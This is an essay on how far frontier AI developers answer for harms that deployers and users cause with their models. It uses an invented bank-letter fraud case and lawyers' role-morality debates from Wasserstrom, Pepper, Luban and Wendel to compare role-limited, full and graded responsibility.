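# Should frontier AI developers answer only for their role, or for what others do with their models?

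## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies train them, and many people and businesses use them, mostly for ordinary purposes but occasionally to hurt somebody. How far should the companies that train the models answer for that harm? Philosophers and lawyers have debated a similar question in legal ethics since the 1970s, which is whether a lawyer who helps a client do something lawful but nasty has personally done anything wrong.

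An invented case shows who the parties are. One company trains a frontier model and sells access to it. A second company uses the model to build a letter-writing assistant for small businesses. A man signs up, tells the assistant that he handles customer messages for a bank, and has it draft polite, well-spelled warnings about a security problem. He sends them to a retired teacher he has never met, and she moves her $40,000 in savings into an account he controls.

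The developer is the company that trained the model and decided how to release it. The deployer is the letter-writing company (some developers use the word "operator" in their documents). The man is the user and the teacher is the victim. Downstream use is whatever the deployer and the user did with the model after the developer made it available. Many developers are also deployers because they run their own chatbots. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run or alter it without further help from the developer.

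Everyone agrees that the man did wrong. The argument is about the developer, and it becomes confused if people use "responsible" without saying which kind of responsibility they mean.

### Four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this point with a story about a sea captain, which Deborah G. Johnson quotes in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The courts found him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to AI, and its four senses fit the fraud case well.

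Causing something is the broadest of them. For Porter and colleagues, an actor need only be a cause of the outcome, even a minor one. Under the test they suggest, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were enough to bring the outcome about. Here the set includes the man's plan, the drafts, the teacher's address and her trust in her bank. Without the drafts the rest of the set is not enough, so the developer, the deployer and the user all count as causes. Being a cause does not by itself make an actor blameworthy. If the man could have written equally good letters himself, the developer's marginal contribution, meaning how much likelier or worse the model made the harm, would be close to zero, even though the model's drafts deceived the teacher.

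Responsibility can also mean having a job to do, as a captain has to keep the passengers safe. Porter and colleagues divide these role-responsibilities into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. They add that, to make sense, a duty should be clear, suit the context, lie within the actor's power and not clash with the actor's other duties. A frontier developer's duties are much less settled than a captain's, and Porter and colleagues accept that the extent of anyone's moral duty to protect people from AI systems can be unclear.

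*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) proposes that when people come to rely on an assistant over weeks and months, its developer owes them the duties of a fiduciary such as a trustee: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Where one company trains the model and another runs the product, each duty falls on whichever company controls the matter it concerns. These duties are owed to the user, so they would not protect the retired teacher, who never used the assistant.

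Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or make them pay. In common-law countries, the teacher's obvious claim would be negligence. She would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the loss was within the scope of the duty.

A court can make someone pay for harm even if they are not to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes a farmer who tried to reduce the risk of his hayrick catching fire but made it worse, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable because his best fell short of what a reasonable person would have done. Strict liability goes further, since the defendant must pay even after taking reasonable care. According to an earlier version of the Stanford entry, someone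 blasting with dynamite has a duty not to injure anyone "full stop", while a driver has a duty only not to injure anyone carelessly. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that this whole branch of law was about who should pay for an injury, not how a wrongdoer would fare "in the courts of heaven". A legislature could therefore impose strict liability on AI developers without finding them at fault.

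A person can also be morally to blame for harm without being criminally liable for it. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, points out that someone who carelessly breaks a vase is to blame for it but has not committed the English offence of criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness.

That leaves moral responsibility, where Duff separates being answerable from being to blame. Suppose a woman comes home to find her parked car smashed, and a neighbour tells her that he drove into it. She should not blame him yet, but she can expect an explanation and fairly criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. If he swerved to avoid a child, he has a justification, because hitting the car was the right thing to do. If the steering failed although he had maintained the car properly, he has an excuse. If he has neither, as when he swerved only to avoid a snail, he is to blame.

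Most accounts give weight to control and knowledge, but in different ways. Porter and colleagues hold that an actor who had no real choice, or who could not reasonably have foreseen the outcome, is not morally responsible for it. Duff holds that a person who does harm through innocent ignorance still owes an explanation, and that the explanation clears him. Duff's account suits the fraud case better because it lets the teacher put her question to the developer before anyone has decided whether the developer was at fault. The dispute is then about which replies are good enough. The developer could give the familiar reply, "We could not have known," or a less familiar one, "We did what a developer is supposed to do, and the rest was up to him," which depends on an idea about roles.

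### Role morality and ordinary morality

Ordinary morality consists of the standards that apply to people as people, whatever their job. In *Ross, Moral Intuitionism, and the Role-Differentiated Amorality of Lawyers*, Wu (2025) describes it using the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties: keep promises, return services, repair the wrongs one has done, be just, do good, avoid doing harm, and improve oneself. None of these duties always outweighs the others. Someone who finds a person with a gunshot wound on the way to meet a friend for lunch has a duty to keep the appointment and a duty to help, and must judge which is weightier without a formula.

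Role morality is the view that a social role can permit or require acts that would be wrong for someone outside it. Luban and Wendel (2017), in *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, trace the modern debate to a 1975 paper by Richard Wasserstrom, a philosopher and civil rights lawyer. His standard example was the parent. An official dividing money among children should not give more to one because he is fond of her, but a parent may favour his own child, even over a needier one, and people would find it strange if he did not.

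The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2006) gives further examples. Jurors should set aside their likes and dislikes. Football players should try to win rather than try to make the match exciting, because a match is more exciting when both sides play to win. Lawyers' one-sided loyalty rests on the same theory, that courts reach fair results when each side's lawyer concentrates on winning. Such roles have limits; players may not bribe the referee, for example. Pogge's doubts begin when a lawyer's conduct hurts an innocent third party, since the opposing side should at least have its own lawyer. The retired teacher is such a third party, because nobody in the chain was acting for her.

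Another of Wasserstrom's examples, the scientist, is closer to AI. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Wasserstrom's "Lawyers as Professionals" (2012) describe the scientist's role as extending human knowledge without considering what others will do with it, as in early research on the atom. Students on the course had to decide whether this description was fair. It is at least as doubtful when applied to a company that chooses its customers and charges them.

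Ethics Unwrapped's *Role Morality*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, uses the term less flatteringly, for the feeling of having permission to harm others in ways that would be wrong without the role. Its example is a doctor who examined an injured plaintiff for the other side's insurer. The doctor found a life-threatening brain aneurysm but said nothing, because the news would have weakened the insurer's defence, and the plaintiff did not find out for two more years. Luban and Wendel use "role morality" for the obligations and permissions themselves. That sense is more useful here because people can feel permitted to do something when they are not. It lets us say that parents have such a permission, that the insurer's doctor had none, and that the developer's case is open.

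A defender of developers might not need to exempt them from ordinary morality. Wu argues that lawyers who keep to their role do not depart from ordinary morality if Ross is right about it. On that view, a role is one more source of moral reasons to weigh with the others.

### Two readings of "full responsibility"

Those who think developers have no special permission sometimes say that developers bear "full responsibility" for what others do with their models. This can mean that a developer gets no exemption for its role, so ordinary morality applies to it as it would to anyone who handed a capable tool to a stranger. It can also mean that the developer takes all the blame for every harm.

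From here on, "full responsibility" means only that developers are not exempt from responsibility for what others do with their models, which is the serious version of the position. The version in which developers bear all the blame is easy to refute, because it would leave none for the man who planned the fraud, wrote to the teacher and took her money.

This position is less severe than it sounds, because by ordinary moral standards people often bear less blame when somebody else freely does the harm. A man who leaves a ladder in his front garden bears far less blame for a burglary than the burglar does. He also bears less than he would if he had propped the ladder up badly and it had fallen on a passer-by, because the burglary happened only when someone else decided to climb it. A developer with no exemption might therefore bear little blame in the fraud case, or more if it had good reason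 to expect the fraud.

It is tempting to explain this by supposing that there is a fixed amount of blame, and that the burglar's large share leaves little for the ladder's owner. That can't be right. *Who Is Responsible*, from Indiana University's philosophy department, follows the idea to its conclusion. If 300 people take part in a murder and the blame divides among them, each is to blame for a three-hundredth of a death. A murderer could shed nearly all his guilt by recruiting a million helpers, each of whom drops one grain of sand into the pit where the victim lies. The ladder's owner gets off lightly because of what he himself did and knew. In the same way, the user's guilt does not settle how much blame the developer deserves. (Money is different. The teacher lost $40,000 and should get it back only once, so a court may well have to divide the bill.)

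Many scholars worry about the opposite problem, that AI will open "responsibility gaps" in which nobody has enough control or understanding to be blamed. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that AI brings an abundance of responsibility instead. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, thinks generative AI redistributes responsibility and sometimes obscures it, since it can be unclear how much belongs to developers, deployers and users. The fraud case, at least, has no such gap, because one person is plainly to blame, though it remains open who else is.

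### The company and its staff

Lawyers are individuals, even in large firms, whereas a developer is a company whose staff might be responsible separately from it. Porter and colleagues treat institutions and individuals as different kinds of actor. Companies are legal persons, and the prevailing view among philosophers is that they are moral agents too, although Porter and colleagues trace a company's agency back to the people in it. They rule out holding AI systems responsible because a system cannot choose not to act as it does, so the model that drafted the bank letters is a cause of the teacher's loss but is not responsible for it.

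People can blame the wrong one of these actors. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle with automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been negligent, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge the company, although Porter and colleagues describe its engineering failures as well documented. A developer might deserve serious blame for a reckless release that most of its staff had no part in and knew nothing about. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an engineer who hid a bad test result might be more at fault than the company that relied on it.

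Staff also have roles within the company. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, imagines a financial adviser who can pass probation only by putting clients into high-risk investments. A safety tester whose manager wants the model out by Friday faces a similar conflict. Porter and colleagues would say that the manager has assigned the task badly, because nobody should have a deadline that conflicts with a duty to make the product acceptably safe. So even if a developer's role in society excuses the company for some downstream harm, whether an employee's role in the company excuses the employee is a separate question.

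### Three positions

One position is that a developer has only the limited duties of its role and does no wrong if it fulfils them. This resembles the "standard conception" of a lawyer's role, on which a lawyer serves the client within the law, does not judge the client's lawful ends and is not to blame for the result. A second position is full responsibility in the no-exemption sense, which means that ordinary morality applies to the developer as it does to everyone else, whatever its role. A third is graded responsibility, the view that a developer's duties rise with its control, its knowledge and its choice of customers. In the fraud case, it would then matter whether the developer had checked who the letter-writing company was and whether anyone had warned it about fake letters from banks.

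## The case for holding developers to the duties of a role

Defenders of the standard conception have spent decades explaining why a lawyer may help with lawful things she thinks are wrong. A developer that wants the same defence must show that the explanation also applies to a company selling access to a model.

### Three principles for lawyers

The legal scholar W. Bradley Wendel breaks the standard conception into three principles. One of them, partisanship, is that a lawyer should advance her client's interests as far as the law allows. If a wealthy client asks her to use a tax loophole, she uses it. Warner (2021) argues in *The Role of Attorney Conscience* that refusing would put her own judgment in place of Congress's.

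Under the principle of neutrality, a lawyer should not consider whether her client's cause or the steps she takes for it are moral, as long as both are lawful. In one of Wasserstrom's examples, a neutral lawyer would draft a will for a client who wants to disinherit her children because they opposed the Vietnam War.

Under the principle of nonaccountability, neither the lawyer nor anyone else should regard her as a wrongdoer if she has kept to partisanship and neutrality. Warner applies this to a custody dispute in which the lawyer's client is a parent who abuses drugs and has been moving the child from one unsafe home to another, while the child's aunt offers a stable home. If the lawyer wins custody for the parent by lawful means, she is not to blame under the principle. Warner defends the standard conception but admits that this result is hard to accept.

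All three principles apply only within the law. Warner's lawyer must refuse to draft a contract for a hired assassin. The man who cheated the retired teacher out of her savings was committing a crime, so a developer in this role could not knowingly help him either. The developer's best defence in that case is that it did not know about the crime and was not responsible for finding out.

A lawful case is a better test. Suppose the man is the teacher's landlord, and she has lived in his flat for thirty years. He wants her out so that he can charge a new tenant more, and he uses the letter-writing assistant to draft a notice that meets every legal requirement. Some people will think he is behaving badly, and others will think he may do as he likes with his own flat. If the standard conception fits developers, nobody should blame the company that trained the model, whichever view of the landlord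 is right.

### Pepper's argument from access to law

Pepper (1986), in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role*, defends the lawyer's role as a good one, and not merely a tolerable one. The argument has five steps:

1. Law is a public good that increases people's autonomy. It forbids things, but it also lets people make wills, form companies and hold each other to contracts.
2. Autonomy is morally good.
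3. In a society with a great deal of law, people often need access to the law in order to act autonomously.
4. Most people can get that access only with a lawyer's help.
5. So a lawyer does good by helping a client with anything lawful, even something she would not do herself.

Pepper describes what the client gains as first-class citizenship. A client whose lawyer turns him away on moral grounds loses some of it, because the lawyer's morals have replaced his own. Pepper feared an "oligarchy of lawyers". *Institutional and Individual Justification in Legal Ethics* (Wendel 2006) explains the phrase as gatekeepers rationing a public good for private moral reasons. If an act is bad enough to stop, legislators should ban it, because they answer to voters and lawyers do not. If lawyers screened their clients' lawful aims, clients would also be treated unequally, since what each could do would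 depend on his lawyer's conscience.

Gillers (1986), in *Can a Good Lawyer Be a Bad Person?*, describes the same idea as a promise. When a society makes something lawful, it implicitly promises that nobody will fail at it just because they lack legal knowledge, and the lawyer keeps that promise on society's behalf.

Pepper knew that the argument had a weakness. If the law is as uncertain and open to manipulation as many American lawyers believe, "stay within the law" is not much of a limit. In *Counseling at the Limits of the Law*, Pepper (1995) returns to this problem with the example of a rural factory that discharges ammonia. The legal limit is 0.05 grams per litre, but the factory's lawyer knows that officials ignore anything up to 0.075. If she tells her client, he may well break the law, but if she doesn't, she withholds something that most American lawyers would count as part of the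 law.

Pepper, the leading defender of the lawyer's role, starts from a presumption that a lawyer should tell her client what the law is, since much of the law cannot work unless lawyers make it known. She may not take an active part in unlawful conduct, but it is unclear whether giving accurate information counts as taking part. Pepper has no simple rule for this, but thinks the answer may vary with how wrong the client's plan is, whether it would seriously harm an innocent person, and how likely the advice is to bring it about. Developers face much the same problem when a model gives accurate information that some users will misuse.

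### Luban's reply and Pepper's rejoinder

The philosopher David Luban replied in the same journal with *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986). The title refers to Aristophanes' comedy *Lysistrata*, in which the women of Greece refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men end a war. The women break no law, and the men have no right to complain. Luban thinks lawyers may likewise withhold their help from projects they disapprove of.

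Luban objects that Pepper conflates the value of choosing freely with the value of what one chooses. A person can autonomously do something wrong, and whoever helps him has helped him do wrong. Legislators also do not necessarily want people to be free to do whatever is lawful. They leave many wrongs legal because it would be too hard to define them or enforce a ban.

Other people often prevent such wrongs. Someone thinks of a nasty but lawful scheme, realises that his friends or employees would never go along with it, and drops it almost without noticing that he had considered it. Luban sees a lawyer's refusal as another such informal obstacle. He also turns the appeal to equality against Pepper, since many Americans cannot afford a lawyer. If first-class citizenship requires one, only some people can buy it, and someone who cared about equality above all might conclude that nobody should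 have it.

Pepper (1986), in *A Rejoinder to Professors Kaufman and Luban*, answers that Luban gives freedom too little independent weight and treats it as what is left where the law cannot reach. Pepper also thinks comparing a lawyer's obligation to a friend's is misleading, because a friend who refuses to help with a scheme does not reduce access to the law, while citizens have full access to their rights only if there are lawyers who do not screen them.

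Pepper's example is a client who asks about the law on euthanasia. The lawyer could tell him that it is murder, and could add that prosecutors sometimes decide not to bring charges and that juries sometimes refuse to convict. Why should what he learns depend on the moral views of the lawyer he happens to have consulted? Pepper calls this "hit-or-miss moral screening". He would have the lawyer give the information and also talk to the client about whether the plan is right. The client then hears a second moral voice but still makes the decision. (Luban does not reject roles altogether, and Wasserman (1990), in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*, examines Luban's four-step test for when one can justify an act.)

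Much of this disagreement depends on how many other lawyers the client could hire. A refusal is an ordinary social check of the kind Luban describes if the client has plenty of other options, but if there are none, the lawyer is deciding what the client may do. Wendel points out that refusals on moral grounds deprive people of lawyers only if many lawyers refuse the same people, and he finds little evidence that they do. One public defender would not build a practice around representing police officers, and a committed Catholic would not help a minor get a court's permission for an abortion. Law students often tell Wendel that they would never work for tobacco companies, but those companies have no trouble hiring elite firms. Lack of money keeps far more people from getting a lawyer than moral refusals do.

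There have been exceptions. In the 1950s and 1960s, almost every white lawyer in the American South refused to represent plaintiffs in civil rights cases. So Luban seems to be right about the usual state of the legal profession, but Pepper is right about what can happen when lawyers share a prejudice.

### Wendel's fidelity to law

Wendel still thinks that lawyers should rarely refuse a client on moral grounds. The reason is that citizens of a free society disagree deeply about morality, and more argument will not settle the disagreement, but they can agree on reasonably fair procedures for making laws and live by the results. A lawyer who turns away a lawful client because she disapproves of him reopens a question that those procedures had settled for the time being. Wendel holds that she shows disrespect for the law even if another lawyer would gladly take the case.

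This argument relies on a distinction that the philosopher John Rawls drew between justifying a practice and justifying a move within it. A baseball player can argue for changing the rules for everybody, but he cannot justify asking for a fourth strike during a game by saying that it would make the game more exciting. Similarly, people who think it wrong that Nazis can have lawyers should criticize the legal system rather than a lawyer who represents Nazis seeking a parade permit.

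Wendel thinks a lawyer should protect the client's legal entitlements, whereas the usual version of partisanship has the lawyer protect the client's interests, which often go further. In one of Pepper's examples, a client wants to claim a tax saving on a reading of the law that would very probably lose in court, knowing that the authorities audit fewer than 2% of such returns. The client has an interest in not being caught, but on Wendel's view that doesn't entitle him to the money.

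The lawyer therefore owes loyalty to the law, which is a narrower duty than loyalty to the public good. Wendel (2021) repeats that a lawyer's basic values do not include the public interest, the common good or justice, and says that the first Trump administration had vindicated this position, which he calls controversial. Simon (2012) objects that Wendel underestimates how much social order depends on informal norms and is utopian about those in power. Luban's point about friends and employees suggests the same weakness. If unwritten norms do much to restrain people, a profession that ignores them removes a restraint that statutes may not replace.

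Wendel would still give lawyers a limited right to refuse work on grounds of conscience. He fears that if they could never refuse, the profession would attract people with little moral sense, who might then do other kinds of harm.

### Spaulding on serving without agreeing

Spaulding (2003), in *Reinterpreting Professional Identity*, also defends client-centred lawyering, but does so by asking whether lawyers should identify with the people they represent. A lawyer with a "thin" professional identity takes on clients and works hard for them whatever she thinks of them, while a lawyer with a "thick" one wants clients whose causes she shares.

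Spaulding discusses a Massachusetts divorce lawyer who represented only women, to fight gender bias in the courts. She turned away a man who had stayed at home for much of his eighteen-year marriage to look after the house and children. The state's anti-discrimination commission awarded him $5,000 for emotional distress. Her motives were good, but Spaulding thinks lawyers who choose clients this way make the role about themselves.

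Spaulding blames lawyers' misconduct on devotion to their own interests, not on the more commonly cited excess of devotion to clients. When a client ends up ruined or in jail and the lawyer has made a lot of money from the scheme, we should doubt the lawyer's claim to have been serving the client. Spaulding also denies that more personal moral accountability would help, because where people disagree about morality, it would only give the lawyer's own concerns more influence. Spaulding therefore treats moral disagreement as a reason to demand a thin identity from those who control access to legal services.

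If control over access is the reason for restraint, AI developers should show restraint too, because they control access to a powerful technology. But a developer that talks of serving its users while profiting from a use that ruins them would be in the same position as Spaulding's well-paid lawyer.

### The parallel for developers

Gillers asks why only lawyers should be able to defend their work by saying that lawful projects should not fail for lack of their help. Suppose a manufacturer could lawfully sell rubber bullets to the apartheid government of South Africa. It would need a lawyer to get an export licence, but it would also need someone to sell it raw materials. If the lawyer can use this defence, why can't the supplier? An AI developer is also a supplier, so it needs an answer to this question.

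The best answer would be that a general-purpose model is more like law than like rubber. It helps people write, calculate, translate, program and find things out, so they can use it for almost any plan. As more people rely on such models, anyone without one is at a disadvantage, much as a person without a lawyer is in court. A company that screens lawful uses would then be interfering with its users' autonomy in the way Pepper feared.

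The parallel is closest when people use a model to learn about the law itself. The teacher, for example, could use the same model to check whether the landlord's notice is valid and how long she has to challenge it. If she cannot afford a lawyer, the model may be her only practical access to the law, and it would be odd to praise lawyers for giving such help while blaming a developer for making it cheap. Pepper's argument applies much less strongly to a request to find weaknesses in a stranger's computer network, since few people need that to be full citizens.

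Moral disagreement among users strengthens the developer's case. People disagree about hunting, abortion, erotic fiction, weapons research and experiments on animals, and many of these activities are lawful in many places. A developer that forbade whatever its staff disliked would impose one side's answer on the other. Wendel's argument supports this only in part, because it concerns clients with legal entitlements and lawyers who also get their powers from the law. A landlord may be legally entitled to serve a notice, but that doesn't give the landlord a general legal entitlement to use a frontier model.

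Deployers usually know more than the developer about how people will use a product. The letter-writing company knows that its customers are small businesses, and it can notice when one starts writing as if he worked for a bank. The developer may see only a request for a polite letter. A rule strict enough to make the model refuse every fraudulent bank warning would probably also keep banks from using it to write real ones.

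### The power of a few suppliers

Wendel's evidence suggested that refusals by lawyers do little harm because different lawyers refuse different people. This may not be true of developers. Only a handful work at the frontier, and they worry about many of the same scandals and regulators, so their rules could easily converge. Each refusal also affects more people. A lawyer who declines turns away one client, who can try another lawyer, but a developer that trains its model to decline something turns away everyone who asks the model for it, including customers of products whose makers never asked for the restriction.

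Pepper's fear of an oligarchy may therefore fit AI better than it fitted the law. A private company's refusal to help with something it finds distasteful is easier to accept than four or five companies deciding what a whole population can get help with, when nobody elected them and users cannot appeal. The southern lawyers of the 1950s show that gatekeepers can agree with each other and be badly wrong.

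Open-weight models weaken this argument because people can run them without the developer. They are less help to people who lack the equipment or skill to run them, or who need a capability that only closed models have. Competition could also weaken the argument if developers came to differ in what they allow as much as lawyers differ in whom they will represent.

Even where the argument works, it gives developers a reason to be slow to refuse lawful requests, but it would clear them of blame for helping only if refusing would have been wrong. A company that was free to refuse can still expect people to ask why it didn't.

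Barristers in England have a better answer to that question than most. Under the "cab-rank" rule they are supposed to take clients in the order they arrive, like taxis in a queue, so critics should not hold a barrister's clients against her. Wendel notes that barristers have many ways round the rule, such as being too busy. American lawyers have no general duty to accept a client, although Wendel finds a weaker version of the same principle behind their rules. To give the barrister's answer, a developer would have to supply every lawful customer for every lawful purpose, as the Pentagon has demanded. A developer that picks its customers or forbids some lawful uses cannot give that answer, because it chooses whom to supply and for what.

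If it is dangerous for a few companies to decide what everyone may do, that is also a reason for legislators to set the limits themselves, or to require developers to serve people on equal terms. Pepper's reasoning supports public control, since he wanted publicly accountable bodies to set the limits.

### The software industry's version

BSA, a trade association that represents software companies, argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (June 2026) that legislators should make each company's responsibilities fit its role.

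BSA divides the supply chain into developers, integrators and deployers. An integrator builds somebody else's model into an application, as the letter-writing company did, and BSA reserves "deployer" for a business that uses the finished product. Each knows different things. A developer can describe how it designed and trained its model but generally cannot see how other companies use it. An integrator knows what changes it has made. A deployer knows what it is using the product for, and can review the outputs, arrange human oversight and deal with complaints.

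BSA argues that dividing duties along these lines would make the rules workable, put the duty to deal with each risk on the company best placed to do so, and avoid requiring companies to control what they cannot. It also cites privacy law, which distinguishes a company that decides why and how to process personal data from one that processes the data on that company's instructions.

Software companies would bear whatever duties legislators create, so they have an interest in narrow ones. BSA would give much of the work to businesses that are often these companies' customers. Even so, BSA may well be right that a developer cannot judge whether a bank has enough staff checking its loan decisions. But BSA speaks of what developers "generally" know, and some know much more, for instance because they run the product themselves or a customer has told them about a problem. If duties should depend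 on information and position, those developers should have more of them.

BSA's proposal is also more modest than the standard conception. It concerns the duties legislators should impose. BSA does not claim that a developer that fulfils them is free of moral blame, and it does not mention moral disagreement or users' autonomy. A developer that wanted to claim nonaccountability would have to rely on Pepper's or Wendel's arguments.

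### The duties that remain

A developer with only the duties of its role would still have to obey the law, including any rules legislators make for AI and the ban on knowingly helping someone commit a crime. If the fraudster had told the developer what the bank letters were for, the developer could not have kept supplying him and claimed to be neutral. Strict liability for some harms would be compatible with this position, because it does not imply fault.

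The developer would also owe honest disclosure. The argument that deployers know best how to use a model safely works only if the developer has told them what it knows about the model, including its weaknesses and any bad test results. Suppose the developer's tests showed that the model would readily write fake warnings from banks. If the developer told the letter-writing company, the company could add its own check. If the developer instead advertised strong protection against fraud, it would have failed in its role and could not pass the blame to a deployer that had believed it.

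The remaining duty is competent design. Lawyers owe their clients competent work, and a developer should likewise take reasonable care that its model does what the company says it does. It is less clear whether competence includes making the model hard to misuse. Safeguards against fraud are consistent with neutrality, which covers only lawful aims, and a defender of this position could require them wherever the danger is obvious and the burden on honest users is small. Pepper's argument is against safeguards that block lawful uses the developer merely dislikes.

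Beyond these duties, the developer would not have to ask whether a lawful customer's plans were good, or look for harm that the law does not require it to prevent. It would therefore not wrong the teacher when her landlord used its model to write a lawful notice. Under Pepper's idea of a moral conversation with the client, the developer could also design the model to ask the landlord whether he would consider giving the teacher longer to move, and then to draft the notice he asked for.

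## The case for holding developers to ordinary morality

The limited-duties view lets a developer leave some moral questions to its customers. Wasserstrom's 1975 paper attacks that sort of permission.

### Wasserstrom's charge

In Wasserstrom's example of the will, most people would think about the children before helping to disinherit them. A neutral lawyer doesn't have to, even though the children lose just as much whoever draws up the will. This troubled Wasserstrom. Lee (2010), in *Roles and Moral Irrelevance*, quotes his remark that the lawyer's role "tends to render irrelevant what would otherwise be morally relevant considerations".

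Wasserstrom's scientist ignores things in the same way when he leaves the uses of his discoveries to others. Unlike parents, lawyers and doctors, he also has no particular person to be loyal to. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, most of these roles involve a special relationship with someone such as a child, a client or a patient, and that relationship helps to explain why favouritism seems acceptable.

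A developer is closer to the scientist than to the parent. It has so many customers that it knows very few of them, and it can hardly claim a special loyalty to a man it had never heard of who wanted letters from a bank.

Even a close relationship might not exempt someone from ordinary morality. The legal scholar Charles Fried argued that a lawyer, like a friend, may put the client's interests ahead of other people's. Luban and Wendel report two replies. The philosopher Susan Wolf pointed out that if you adopt your friend's interests as your own, you become responsible for them. William Simon complained that someone who adopts another person's interests for money sounds less like a friend than a prostitute.

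Wasserstrom thought anyone who defends a role's special permissions has to prove they are desirable with arguments from outside the role, so "that's what lawyers do" would not count. He accepted the proof for criminal defence, because prison is so serious, the state has such vast resources and punishment may not be right even for the guilty. He doubted it held for most other legal work. He knew the democratic argument for neutrality, and warned of an "oligarchy of lawyers" eleven years before Pepper did, but he thought such arguments required great confidence in the institutions concerned.

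### Luban's four steps

How good does an institution have to be before it can excuse what people do for it? Luban proposed a test in his book *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), which Wasserman sets out in detail. Someone who wants her role to excuse an act that ordinary morality condemns must show four things:

1. The institution she works for does moral good.
2. The institution needs somebody in her role.
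3. The role needs a certain obligation.
4. The obligation requires the act.

A developer's appeal to her role is a weaker excuse if any step in the argument for it is weak. Even flawless reasoning about her obligations will not help much if the institution does little good. She must then weigh the excuse against the ordinary moral reasons for refusing.

Luban's first example is a logistics officer for a famine-relief charity who needs trucks to carry food. The trucks belong to a powerful local boss. She overhears him ordering a murder for that night, and he discovers that she heard. He tells her that she will not get the trucks if the victim is warned and escapes. She could defend her silence by saying that it gets the trucks, that finding trucks is her job, that the charity needs somebody to do that job, and that the charity saves many innocent lives. Luban thinks these reasons together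 can outweigh what she owes the intended victim.

He then replaces the witness with an anthropologist in the same village, who can continue her research only if she keeps quiet. Her role does not excuse her silence, because what she would learn is not worth a man's life. She is much like Wasserstrom's scientist.

Luban's other example is the Lake Pleasant bodies case, a real case from New York. A man charged with one murder told his lawyers about two more victims, whom the authorities still listed as missing. The lawyers found and photographed the bodies and told nobody, while the families went on hoping that their children were alive. Here too Luban works through the steps. The duty of confidentiality required the lawyers' silence, a defence lawyer needs that duty to do her job properly, the adversary system needs defence lawyers, and the system protects individuals from the state.

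### Criminal and civil cases

Luban accepts the Lake Pleasant lawyers' excuse because of his view of criminal defence. Edmundson (1990) explains in *Lawyers' Justice* that Luban sees its main purpose as protecting people from the state, even if justice suffers somewhat. The state is powerful and can do terrible things, so it makes sense to give accused people more protection than they strictly deserve. Luban extends this reasoning to other weak people facing powerful institutions, including private ones.

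An ordinary civil suit between evenly matched parties has a different purpose, which is to give each side what the law says it should have. Luban finds only a pragmatic justification for using partisan lawyers in such suits, which is that the alternatives are no better. He concludes that such a system can excuse only trivial departures from ordinary morality. In one of his examples, a wealthy man owed $5,000 to an old friend who had once worked for him, and his lawyer got him out of paying because the legal deadline for claiming the money had passed. Luban would not accept the system as an excuse for what the lawyer did.

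Luban and Wendel describe a much uglier civil case over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused infections that left thousands of women sterile. When women sued, the company's lawyers asked them about anal sex, how they wiped themselves after using the toilet, and the names and addresses of all their sexual partners other than their husbands. The lawyers said the answers might reveal another cause of infection, and the judge allowed the questions. Many women dropped their cases. Luban and Wendel accept that the lawyers were defending their client's autonomy. But the lawyers did so by humiliating injured people, and they can't take credit for the defense without also accepting responsibility for the humiliation.

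Edmundson thinks Luban distinguishes too sharply between criminal and civil cases. Crimes usually have victims too, and a rape victim may have as much at stake when a court acquits her attacker as an injured person has in a civil suit. Civil courts also keep the peace, which they can do only if both sides feel that someone has fought for them. Edmundson suspects that people find the Lake Pleasant lawyers' silence easier to accept because their client had so much to lose. But a client can have a lot to lose in a civil case as well, and Luban himself said he would rather spend thirty days in jail than pay a $20,000 fine.

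These are good objections to the line Luban drew, but they do less to weaken the idea behind it, which is that a role excuses more when the institution does more good.

### Wasserman's objection and Rawls's distinction

Wasserman has a more basic objection. If an act makes no difference to an institution, it is unclear how the institution's good could excuse it. The relief officer gets the trucks by staying silent, and without them people starve. The Lake Pleasant lawyers' silence achieved nothing comparable. They might have tipped off the authorities without their client suspecting them, and criminal defence would have carried on as before. Luban himself concedes that a single breach of a role does little harm unless many other people do the same.

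The four steps then seem to amount to asking whether this particular act does more good than harm, which ordinary morality would have asked anyway. The relief officer may have an excuse on that test, but the lawyers may well not. This is awkward for Luban, because he particularly wanted to excuse criminal defence lawyers.

The obvious reply is Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it, which Wendel used against lawyers who turn clients away. Rawls's examples were punishment and promises. Legislators set up a system of punishment for its benefits, such as deterring crime, but a judge within the system has to ask what the defendant did and what he deserves. She may not convict an innocent man to prevent a riot, even if the riot will kill more innocent people. Confidentiality might work the same way. Clients confide in lawyers because lawyers do not decide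 case by case whether to keep quiet, so it is for legislators, not the lawyer, to ask how much harm one breach would do.

This answers part of the objection by explaining why a good practice may need a rule stricter than most individual cases require. Wasserman agrees that if defence lawyers could make exceptions, the exceptions would soon replace the rule. But it does not explain why someone should obey the rule when breaking it would prevent serious harm without damaging the practice. Wasserman says Rawls left this unexplained, and counts it among the unsolved mysteries of role morality.

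Wasserman can defend the Lake Pleasant lawyers without appealing to a special morality for roles. If they got their client to talk by promising to keep his secrets, they had to keep quiet because people should keep their promises. Anyone else who had made that promise would have had the same reason to keep quiet.

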